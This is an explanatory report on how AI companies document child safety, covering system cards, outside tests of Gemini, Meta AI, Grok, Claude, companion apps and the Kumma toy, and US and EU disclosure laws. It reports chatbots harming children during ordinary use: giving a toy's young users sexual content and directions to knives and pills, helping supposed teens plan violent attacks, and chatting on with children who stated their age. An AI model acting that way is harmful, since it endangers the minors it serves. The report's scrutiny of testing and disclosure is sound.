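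Comparable tests would remove much of this disadvantage, but developers cannot freely share a set of illegal images. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a verified test set on a secure server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results for each type of material and group of children without seeing the images. Medical researchers already use similar arrangements for patients' data. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

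Until such tests exist, nobody outside these companies can say how OpenAI's classifier compares with the others, or whether the others have the same racial gap. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

### Could the details help offenders?

The most serious objection to publishing is that an offender could read about a classifier's weaknesses and exploit them. François and colleagues call this concern legitimate, but reply that most computer security experts think relying on secrecy alone does more harm than good, because attackers find weaknesses anyway. The better approach is to use several protections, so that getting past one is not enough.

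That answer is mostly convincing for the kind of information in this card. An offender can't use an average detection rate to work out how to alter a particular image so that it passes. Access to the classifier itself would be much more dangerous, because an offender could keep testing images against it, and OpenAI restricts that access to vetted organisations. The answer is less convincing where the card identifies a whole kind of material that the classifier handles badly or that OpenAI has not tested. Several layers of protection help there only if the service has them, and a small company using one free classifier may not. But the warning is also most useful to such a company, which would otherwise have no reason to look for a second tool.

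The April appeal also covered programs that look for grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them, and for signs of self-harm. For grooming, François and colleagues want developers to say whether they trained on real or invented conversations, and how well the program works in different languages. A self-harm program that is too sensitive may put teenagers looking for support under surveillance, while one that is not sensitive enough will miss real crises. ChatGPT's parental alerts involve the same trade-off, so a card for them would need to report both missed alerts and the share of alerts that concern a teenager who was not in danger.

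## What is published about companion apps, AI toys and other chatbots used by children

Many chatbots that children use have much less published documentation than OpenAI's classifier card provides for a tool children never use. Google reports that a recent Gemini model passed its child-safety tests but gives no scores. No system card was found for Kumma, a talking teddy bear, or for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Companion apps are chatbots built around a continuing friendship, romance or role-play with a character.

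Google DeepMind describes its list of model cards as comprehensive, so a Google product missing from the list very probably has no card. For other companies' products, failing to find a document is weaker evidence that none exists. A toy maker, for example, might show test results to a retailer or a school without publishing them.

### Gemini for teenagers and younger children

Google offers Gemini to teenagers with added protections and to younger children through parent-supervised accounts. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* calls the version for younger children the first major AI chatbot intended for that age group. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, with entries up to 5 November 2026, has no card for either version because it covers models, not the products built from them.

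The closest thing is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a card from September for one of the models in the Gemini app. The model also runs in AI Mode, which answers questions in Google Search, and in Antigravity, a Google product for software developers. Specialist teams outside the model's development team tried to make it misbehave, and Google reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety. Google publishes neither the thresholds nor the scores, so parents can't tell how strict the standard is or whether the model passed comfortably.

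The card does give figures for general safety, as changes from the previous model. On a test in several languages where a lower score is better, the score rose by 5.4 percentage points, which Google calls a slight regression. Whether it is slight depends on the starting point, which Google doesn't give. A rise from 2% to 7.4% would mean almost four times as many failures, while a rise from 40% to 45.4% would be a much smaller relative increase. Google says its reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, but it gives no count of either. OpenAI's similar explanation about nicknames has the same weakness.

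Google has said more about its rules for young users than about its test results. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, adapted from a March 2026 speech, says the company stops its models from claiming to be sentient, simulating romance or flirting. EMARKETER's *Google rolls out Gemini mental health features* adds that Gemini should avoid language that simulates intimacy or expresses needs. Google uses automatic tests for part of this, to help keep young people from forming unhealthy attachments to its AI products, according to its *AI Literacy Hub and Digital Well-being*. These tests sound similar to OpenAI's under-18 evaluation of emotional reliance, but Google has not published a score from them.

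According to the roadmap, Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. That total covers all the team's work on text, audio, images, video and AI agents, including its tests for young people. It measures how much testing Google did, not how well the products performed.

Common Sense Media, an outside tester, rated both youth versions of Gemini "High Risk" in *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) and concluded that they seemed to be the adult product with extra safety features. It found that the under-13 version still shared material younger children weren't ready for, and recommended that children use it only in moderation and with direct supervision. The group's *Gemini with Teen Protections* reports that the teen version gave helpful answers about mental health only when testers wrote short prompts and made the problem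 obvious, so a teenager who hints at a problem over half an hour would be harder for it to help.

In July 2026, Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) gave AI Mode and the AI summaries above search results its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk". The ratings for search and the Gemini app are ten months apart and concern earlier models than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they don't prove that search is now more dangerous for a child than the app. One model card is still a poor guide to both, because a child may reach the app through a parent's supervised account, whereas the assessment describes the AI features in search as unavoidable.

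### Meta AI, Grok and Claude

No card turned up for Meta's assistant, Meta AI, as a finished product. Meta did publish documentation for Llama 4, a model that other companies can also use. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), this documentation emphasises environmental impact, safeguards and critical risks, among other things. The documentation may no longer describe the model behind Meta AI, and it cannot show how the assistant treats a teenager. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* reports that when a tester with a teenager's account wrote that a flower looked delicious and asked whether to eat it, Meta AI agreed.

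The cards for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, cover child safety in a narrower sense. The *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) reports tests of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes, including making or distributing child sexual abuse material. These tests are important for protecting children from adults who misuse Grok, but they don't show how Grok would respond to a twelve-year-old user. Grok also has "companions", animated characters that users can talk to, but no card for them turned up. The most recent xAI card that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed, for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge.

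Anthropic's terms require Claude users to be at least 18, and Claude has no teen mode to test, so its lack of teen scores is less surprising than it would be for Gemini. But age limits are easy to ignore, and outside testers have treated Claude as something teenagers use. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested it alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that companies had improved their chatbots' responses to explicit talk of suicide, but the chatbots still missed warning signs of common conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The group estimates that about 20% of young people have a diagnosed mental health condition.

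### Companion apps

Character.AI has the most obvious need for a published test of its age checks. It closed open-ended chat to users under 18 in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, so a fifteen-year-old's safety on the service depends heavily on whether Character.AI can tell their age. A useful system card would give the share of teenagers the company mistakes for adults.

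The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika, through accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks, and that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. The investigation was published in March 2026, a few months after Character.AI banned teenagers from talking to its characters. If the testing took place before the ban, the result applies to a service that teenagers can no longer officially use, but if it took place afterwards, the accounts should have been blocked from those conversations.

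The table summarises the public documents found for each product by early December 2026. "None on Google's list" is a stronger finding than "none found", because a product marked "none found" may still have a document.

| Product | Latest card found | What it reports about young users | Card for the finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for teenagers | Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 (model) | Met child-safety thresholds; no figures | None on Google's list |
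| Gemini for under-13s | The same | The same | None on Google's list |
| Guided Learning, Gemini's tutoring tool | The same | Nothing separate on tutoring | None on Google's list |
| Meta AI | Llama 4, 2025 (model) | No test of how it treats young users found | None found |
| Grok and its companions | Grok 4.1, November 2025 (model) | No test of how it treats young users found | None found |
| Claude | Fable 5.2, November 2026 (model and safeguards) | No teen version to test; minimum age 18 | The same card covers some of the product's safeguards |
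| Character.AI | None found | None found | None found |
| Replika | None found | None found | None found |
| Kumma, a talking teddy bear | None found | None found | None found |

Most of the public evidence about these finished products comes from outsiders. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* lists 22 reviews and applies its strictest standard to products made for children and classrooms. In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) used multi-step attacks to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI as the public uses them. The Centre identifies three levels of safety measures, and the model's own training is only the first.

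### Kumma and the gap in the supply chain

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it for the annual report *Trouble in Toyland*. The bear ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Testers' conversations with it lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Kumma told them where to find knives and pills and explained how to light a match. When a tester raised a sexual topic, it went into detail and introduced other sexual topics, including bondage. Its protections worked less well in long conversations than in short ones, which is a problem because a child may talk to a toy all afternoon.

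OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its rules, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. Sales resumed before the end of the month, after what the company said was a week of review, testing and strengthening its safety modules. No published results from those tests were found. Parents considering the bear for Christmas had the company's assurance that it was now safe and a consumer group's detailed account of the earlier problems.

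That parent could not have learned about Kumma's risks from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, because OpenAI tested the model before the toy existed. FoloToy bought access to the model through OpenAI's programming interface and built the rest of the toy itself. A toy maker in this position writes the instructions that give the character its personality, chooses the filters and decides how long a conversation can last. It may also add a program that turns a small child's speech into text, and the model then has to respond to text that includes any mistakes the program makes.

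Even OpenAI's newer under-18 evaluations would help little with toys, because the rules behind them are for users aged 13 to 17. They measure things like whether a model encourages a teenager's eating disorder. A four-year-old with an AI teddy bear might believe that the bear is alive, or follow an instruction that a teenager would recognise as silly. A model could therefore do very well in all six of OpenAI's categories and still be unsuitable for a toy.

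OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* puts the responsibility on whoever builds the product. Businesses that serve minors must take reasonable steps to keep the content safe and suitable for their age, which may include filters, monitoring and a way to escalate dangerous conversations. They should use OpenAI's latest flagship models. Before processing personal information from children under 13, they must arrange for OpenAI to retain none of the data. OpenAI can audit these businesses and suspend those that repeatedly or seriously break the rules, but the guidance doesn't require or recommend that they publish any tests.

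This division of labour makes some sense, because OpenAI cannot test every toy that uses its models, and the toy maker knows who the toy is for. But each company can treat testing the toy as the other's responsibility. OpenAI can cite its long system card for the model and its policy telling customers to be careful, while the toy maker can advertise a well-known model with an impressive safety record. A buyer may reasonably assume that somebody has tested the toy, even if neither company has.

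The same gap exists for tutors when an education company builds on another firm's model. A tutor can be harmless in conversation and still teach badly, so its card would also need to include how often it gives wrong answers or does the student's homework. Google makes both Guided Learning, a tutor that breaks problems into steps, and the model it runs on, so it could test the whole product without anyone else's permission. Google publishes research on AI for education, but its list of cards has no entry for Guided Learning.

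A toy maker could publish much of the missing information in a couple of pages. FoloToy, for example, could state the ages Kumma is for and the exact model it uses, then report results from a few hundred staged conversations, with separate figures for the first five minutes and the end of an hour. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. The work would take a small company time and money, but would probably cost less than losing a week of sales.

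### What chatbots do when a child gives their age

A young child using an ordinary chatbot gets the protections built for children only if the child is recognised as one. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, tested this on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, except those using Google's supervised accounts. The researchers ran 1,050 conversations through the chatbots' websites in December 2025 and January 2026, without logging in.

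The researchers wrote prompts as if from children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match. Some stated the age directly, as in "i am 9 years old". Others only hinted at it by mentioning a cartoon or a school science project. After each prompt, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. They ended every conversation by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still answer.

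| What the child had written | Guesses under 13 |
|---|---|
| One direct statement of age | 280 of 300 (93%) |
| One hint | 67 of 360 (19%) |
| Six hints in the same conversation | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Six hints, 11-year-olds only | 1 of 15 (7%) |

None of the chatbots blocked a child in any of the conversations. The results for hints show that it would be hard to rely on guessing a child's age, especially for older children. But 300 of the conversations consisted of a direct statement of age followed by the two checks. If these conversations were independent, a system that blocked even 1% of children who stated their age would have had only about a 5% chance of blocking none of them.

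Figueira and colleagues call this "willful ignorance" and argue that a stated age can give a company actual knowledge that the user is a child. Their evidence that the companies failed to act is stronger than their evidence about why. In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly calculated that a child born in July 2020 was five, then insisted that the child was 16. That looks more like an arithmetic mistake than a policy of ignoring children's ages. A chatbot's guess in conversation is also separate from any age-estimation system the company runs in the background, which may need an account and more than a few minutes of use. OpenAI and Character.AI had both announced such systems to identify users under 18, but had not disclosed details or whether the systems also cover children under 13.

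The study therefore can't show how well the companies' age estimates work for a child with an account. It does show that a nine-year-old who opens these websites without logging in and gives their real age can keep chatting. None of the cards in the table would have revealed this, because it is a fact about the product.

### Two surveys of what companies disclose

The *AI Transparency Atlas* is the most systematic survey of these documents. Mamirov and colleagues gave the documentation for each of 50 models a score out of 100. For every item on their list, a program searched the web for public information, and three language models classified it by majority vote as detailed, superficial or absent. The survey cost less than $3 in total, so anyone could repeat it often.

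Child safety testing was among the largest gaps. Child safety, invented facts and deceptive behaviour were each worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. Developers lost 116 points (58%) for child safety, 124 for invented facts and 148 for deceptive behaviour.

The weights affect that ranking. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, was worth only 2 points. Even if no developer had published anything about it, 50 models would have lost only 100 points in total, too few to place it among the three largest gaps. The paper also describes its list as having 23 subsections, but its table of weights has 36. This makes little difference to the finding on child safety, but it is a reason for some caution about the finer details.

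A developer that published nothing on child safety, the information a parent wants, could still score 96. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leading companies at about 80%, although no test of how Grok treats young users was found. The Atlas also scores how fully a company documents its tests, regardless of the results, so a company that described in detail how its chatbot failed half its child-safety tests would score higher than one with a very safe chatbot and no documentation.

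In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, a study from George Washington University, Aaronson and Moreno examined fewer companies more closely: OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They read the companies' websites and terms of use, then their technical documents, then asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company the same five questions about users' rights and welfare. They did this work around the end of 2025, before OpenAI began publishing scores for teenagers.

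| Company | User welfare in technical documents | Policy on self-harm on its website |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Describes evaluations for child safety and harmful content | Yes |
| OpenAI | Covers emotional dependency, mental health symptoms and health answers | Yes |
| xAI | Limited; mostly refusals and the control of the model | No |
| DeepSeek | Limited; mostly technical design | Yes |

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that Google and OpenAI do more to protect users than the other two companies, but they could not judge whether those efforts work. They also found little connection between the terms that users agree to and the documents describing how developers train the models. None of the four companies' websites named a person responsible for how the company's chatbot treats people, so a parent who found something dangerous would struggle to work out whom to tell.

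The chatbots' answers were more detailed than the companies' documents but may not be more helpful, because chatbots produce plausible text and are not a reliable source on how their own systems work, as Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge. For example, Grok 4's reply included the claim that it follows its self-harm protocol "every single time" when a risk is genuine and imminent, which is not a test result. On privacy, GPT-4o's answer was that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5's was that it may do so unless they opt out. A family that asked the wrong model could easily leave the training setting on.

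For the same reason, their finding that companies respond to users' concerns is weaker than it looks. The newer chatbots mostly described more specific protocols, and the researchers inferred that developers had changed the training. That may well be true, but a chatbot can learn to describe a good protocol without following it. Testing whether it follows the protocol would require simulated conversations with a distressed user, like those that OpenAI and Common Sense Media's testers run.

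### Tests that companies keep to themselves

Some test results are not published. According to The Next Web's summary of a WIRED magazine investigation, hundreds of contractors on a project for Meta, known internally as Cannes, posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They set up accounts with false birth dates, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. The work was still going on in April 2026.

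One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, about eleven times as many as Common Sense Media's institute later used for ChatGPT for Teens. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, which included hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds about eating disorders and at least 239 about sex or romance. In one prompt, a contractor played a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. Meta may therefore hold one of the largest comparisons of how chatbots respond to teenagers in crisis, which parents can't see.

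Meta calls this kind of testing responsible and standard in the industry, and says it doesn't use the results to train its own models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts and disagreed. She said a long project with accounts disguised as children's goes beyond what is usually meant by a standard evaluation, and that safety can become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices".

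The secrecy of Meta's tests is harder to justify than the disguise. Testers have to pose as teenagers to see what a teenager sees, and Common Sense Media does the same. An independent group, however, publishes its findings, so parents can act on them and the company can dispute them. Meta's results could help Meta improve its own chatbot, but they didn't help the teenagers using the three products it tested, whose makers didn't know the tests had happened.

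Publishing would also have caused problems, because readers would have had good reason to distrust a company that reported only its competitors' failures, and none of the three competitors had authorised the work. OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing, a rule that as written could also apply to a non-profit or a university. Google responded that its own checks showed Gemini answering in line with its policies, but the public has to take those results on trust too.

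Meta's own products have also done badly in tests that families would not normally hear about, and Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported one case in February. If a company holds back a chatbot because it tested very badly, the safeguard has worked, but without a release there is no system card, so other developers building something similar learn nothing from the test.

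## What the law requires companies to publish

Meta could keep its tests with users presented as teenagers private because no law required it to publish them. Three US states have since passed laws that require AI developers to publish some safety results, and California also requires chatbot companies to protect minors. But the publication rules cover disasters, and the child-protection rules let companies keep most of their test results private. No enacted law found by early December 2026 requires a company to publish its chatbot's scores on child-safety tests.

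### Laws for frontier models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, became the model for later laws. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes it as a pared-back successor to a bill vetoed the year before. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). Only a handful of models exceed that amount, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

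California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A developer can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

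New York and Illinois have copied most of these rules, while the European Union has its own approach.

| Law | Who is covered | Published at release | Sent only to a regulator | Harms that count | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Critical incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Catastrophic risk | Mostly since 1 January 2026 |
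| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | The same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same, with a yearly audit published separately | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | Virtually the same | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | A summary of training data; under the code, sometimes a summarised safety report | Full safety report, serious incidents, technical documents on request | Systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

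New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. A large developer that fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

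Illinois added the biggest new requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the companies must also publish the results. The version the state senate approved, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives a developer 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on catastrophic risk, so a company could pass even if its chatbot treats teenagers badly.

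All three state laws let companies remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. These exceptions easily cover OpenAI's decision not to name the products that Astra broke into. OpenAI probably doesn't need an exception to leave four private testing firms unnamed, because California requires a summary of how far outsiders were involved, not their names.

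The EU's AI Act covers more companies, but more of the safety evidence goes only to the regulator. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, which OpenAI's card for Astra covers in a few sentences. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks. Following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of these models, but they publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

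The state laws emphasize the same kind of testing as the frontier cards. The largest part of Astra's card is the assessment under OpenAI's safety framework, and the laws require large developers to publish a summary of roughly that kind of assessment. The tests closest to everyday use are mostly voluntary.

### Would one teenager's self-harm count?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release, will play a substantial part in the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

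- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the one in Illinois virtually identical.

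If a chatbot built on a frontier model encouraged a fifteen-year-old to hurt herself and she was seriously injured, her case would not meet the definition, which requires at least 51 victims. The chatbot's conduct also fits the list poorly, because it didn't help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and encouraging self-harm is not one of the named crimes. A lawyer might argue that driving someone to suicide amounts to murder, but California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime, and there would still be too few victims.

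If the same fault led 60 teenagers to injure themselves over three months, the total would be high enough, but each teenager would have been hurt in a different conversation. SB 53 does not define "incident", so someone could argue that the faulty release was one incident with 60 victims. Counting 60 incidents seems the more natural reading. Even if it were one incident, the list of conduct would still be an obstacle.

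The law has a second category, the "critical safety incident", which can apply even if only one person is harmed. It includes losing control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury. But a chatbot giving harmful advice during ordinary use does not clearly count as a loss of control. Even if it did, the company would report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the report would be exempt from public-records requests.

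The European definition is wider because it includes negative effects on public health or safety that can spread at scale. A pattern of harm among many teenagers might therefore qualify, although a single injury would not. The code requires companies always to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, which is very different from a chatbot becoming too close to one lonely boy.

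SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to report the fall in GPT-6 Luna's under-18 scores, which the company published voluntarily in its October card.

### Laws for chatbots and minors

California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm and to publish its details. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the companies must also tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material.

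From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and a state office will post the data. Like the total of ChatGPT's hotline messages, this count can rise simply because more users are in distress, so it is not a test result. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires a self-harm protocol and reminders that the user is talking to an AI, but it does not require companies to publish test results.

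California's AB 1064 would have gone much further. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of sexually explicit conversations or of promoting harm such as suicide or eating disorders, according to a news story reposted by MEXC. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether".

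Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure modelled on it, and OpenAI proposed a narrower one. The two merged their proposals in January 2026. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* calls the alliance surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the vetoed bill. According to Common Sense Media, the joint proposal would have required age checks and parental controls and banned simulated romance with minors. It also included independent safety audits, but Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* says these would have been reported to the state attorney general rather than to the public.

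One critic told LAist that the measure would be hard to correct because the legislature could change it later only by a two-thirds vote. When LAist reported on it, the sponsors still had to collect 546,651 valid signatures. By April, an industry letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), referred to the ballot proposals in the past tense. No evidence was found that the joint measure qualified for the November ballot.

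The legislature instead passed SB 1119, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

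| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What companies must publish | Child-safety test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force; SB 1119 deletes its rules for known minors | Details of the self-harm protocol | No |
| AB 1064, California | Vetoed in October 2025 | Nothing | No |
| OpenAI and Common Sense Media's ballot proposal | Not found to have qualified | No public audit reports in the descriptions found | None found |
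| SB 1119, California | Signed; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | A child safety policy and, later, a high-level audit summary | No |
| HB 4705, Illinois | Introduced; no later action found | A public safety and child protection plan | None in the official synopsis |
| Model Safe AI for Kids Act | A proposal for states to adopt | Full evaluation reports | Yes |

The Illinois bill in the table, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, is an attempt to combine the two kinds of law. It proposed a single published plan for frontier developers and large chatbot providers, covering both public safety and child protection. SB 315, which Illinois enacted, requires no such plan for children.

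### What Adam's Law keeps private

Adam's Law applies even if only one child is harmed. The text, published by CalMatters (2026), covers "reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm" to a child, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romance with a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. If a violation of these rules injures a child, the family can sue.

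The law also requires companies to document much of what a good system card would contain, but they don't have to publish it. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must write a risk assessment that summarises the results of any evaluation of each covered harm. It must describe its methods and name any child-safety experts it consulted in designing new methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests.

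The public gets a child safety policy instead, a "high-level description" of how the chatbot prevents harm, checks ages and responds to a crisis. Suppose that in late 2027 a new model's score for emotional reliance falls from 0.927 to 0.734, as Luna's did. The company would have to record the result and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it had identified. Its published policy could still be a few paragraphs about how it designs its chatbot to discourage dependence that mention neither score.

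The audits will make somewhat more information public. Companies already offering a chatbot must have their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years, or sooner if a major change increases the risk to children. The auditor's report must document the tests of the company's safeguards. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the company must post a high-level summary of the auditor's findings, but the summary need not include scores. The attorney general also receives a summary, but can obtain the full report only for cause and must then keep it confidential. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and another bill determines which applies, but both have the same rule on publication.

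An earlier draft of the law would have made much more information public. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, it called for a yearly report by the attorney general with a summary of each audit, rates of compliance and common failings. It would also have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. The final law has neither provision. Lawmakers said the audit reports should be kept secret to protect companies' proprietary information. That is a weak reason to hide how often a filter fails, though a fair one to hide how it works.

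Smaller companies will disclose even less, because those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. That probably includes FoloToy, the maker of the talking bear Kumma. If Kumma counts as a companion chatbot, FoloToy will still have to write a risk assessment and publish a safety policy to sell it in California. The law puts the duty on whoever offers the chatbot to users, so the toy maker, rather than the model's developer, would have to assess the finished toy.

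Companies that ban minors have to publish a high-level description of their age checks, but not how often those checks wrongly classify teenagers as adults.

The law is also less strict about parental alerts than Lecher's summary suggests when it says that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the threat is credible and imminent, the company must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child an easy way to reach a crisis line, or do both. The company has a stronger duty to notify a parent once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

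Public prosecutors can sue a company that fails to publish its policy or audit summary, and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one. Families cannot sue over that failure alone. It isn't clear how a court would count the children affected by an unpublished document.

### A certificate or a report

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model law, the *Safe AI for Kids Act*, that would go well beyond California's. It would bar companies from releasing a chatbot that minors are likely to use, or one for the general public, until an independent evaluator had certified it. The model law has no legal force unless a state legislature adopts it.

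A state agency would first write the standards, with advice from experts in child development, adolescent mental health and AI safety. It would keep a list of at least five qualified evaluators and assign one to each company. The evaluator would play minors of different ages, hold long conversations and try to break the protections. It would have to cover five kinds of harm:

- mental health, including emotional dependency and grooming
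- physical harm to the child or others
- the handling of children's data
- design unsuitable for the child's age
- financial exploitation

The Future of Life Institute says the model act aims to make AI safe "before kids use it". Much of the act is about keeping evaluators independent. In California and Illinois, companies hire their own auditors but cannot make payment depend on the result. Under the model act, companies would instead pay fees into a state fund that pays the evaluators, and no evaluator could serve the same company for more than two cycles in a row.

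A company would also count as knowing that a user is a minor if the user stated their age in the chat. Figueira and colleagues found that five chatbots kept talking to supposed children who had done so. Under this definition, none of the companies could claim ignorance as a defense.

A certificate is easy for a parent to use, and it can keep a dangerous product off the market, which a published report cannot do. But it shows only whether a product met the standard. If the standard is a pass rate of 95%, a chatbot that scores 95.1% and one that scores 99.9% get the same certificate, although the first fails almost 50 times as often. A chatbot could also fall from 99% to 96% between versions, failing four times as often, and keep its certificate.

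Someone also has to choose the standard and the number of tests. If the state allowed a failure rate of at most 1%, an evaluator who ran 300 independent conversations and saw no failures could be about 95% confident that the true rate was within the limit. After 50 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 6%, but the certificate would look the same to a parent.

The model act avoids part of this problem by requiring both a certificate, which determines whether the company may release the product, and an evaluation report, which goes to the state agency and the public. If the report included scores, readers could see whether a product passed narrowly or scored lower than its previous version. The act does not list what each report must contain, so the agency would have to specify that in its standards.

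Its most difficult provision covers updates. A company would need a new evaluation after any substantive change to the model, filters, data practices or content policies, and at least once a year. OpenAI's new models of August, September and October 2026 could all have required a new evaluation before they reached teenagers. That might have stopped the October update, but the rule could also delay a repair to a filter that was failing to protect children, because the text contains no exception for urgent safety fixes.

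### False claims about safety

These laws are little help if a company publishes a false child-safety score. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements only when they concern catastrophic risk or, for large developers, compliance with their own safety frameworks. Claims about teenagers' safety mostly fall under ordinary consumer-protection law.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims in most industries. Under its long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A promise that parents will receive an alert is objective because it can be checked, unlike a vague statement such as "We care about young people."

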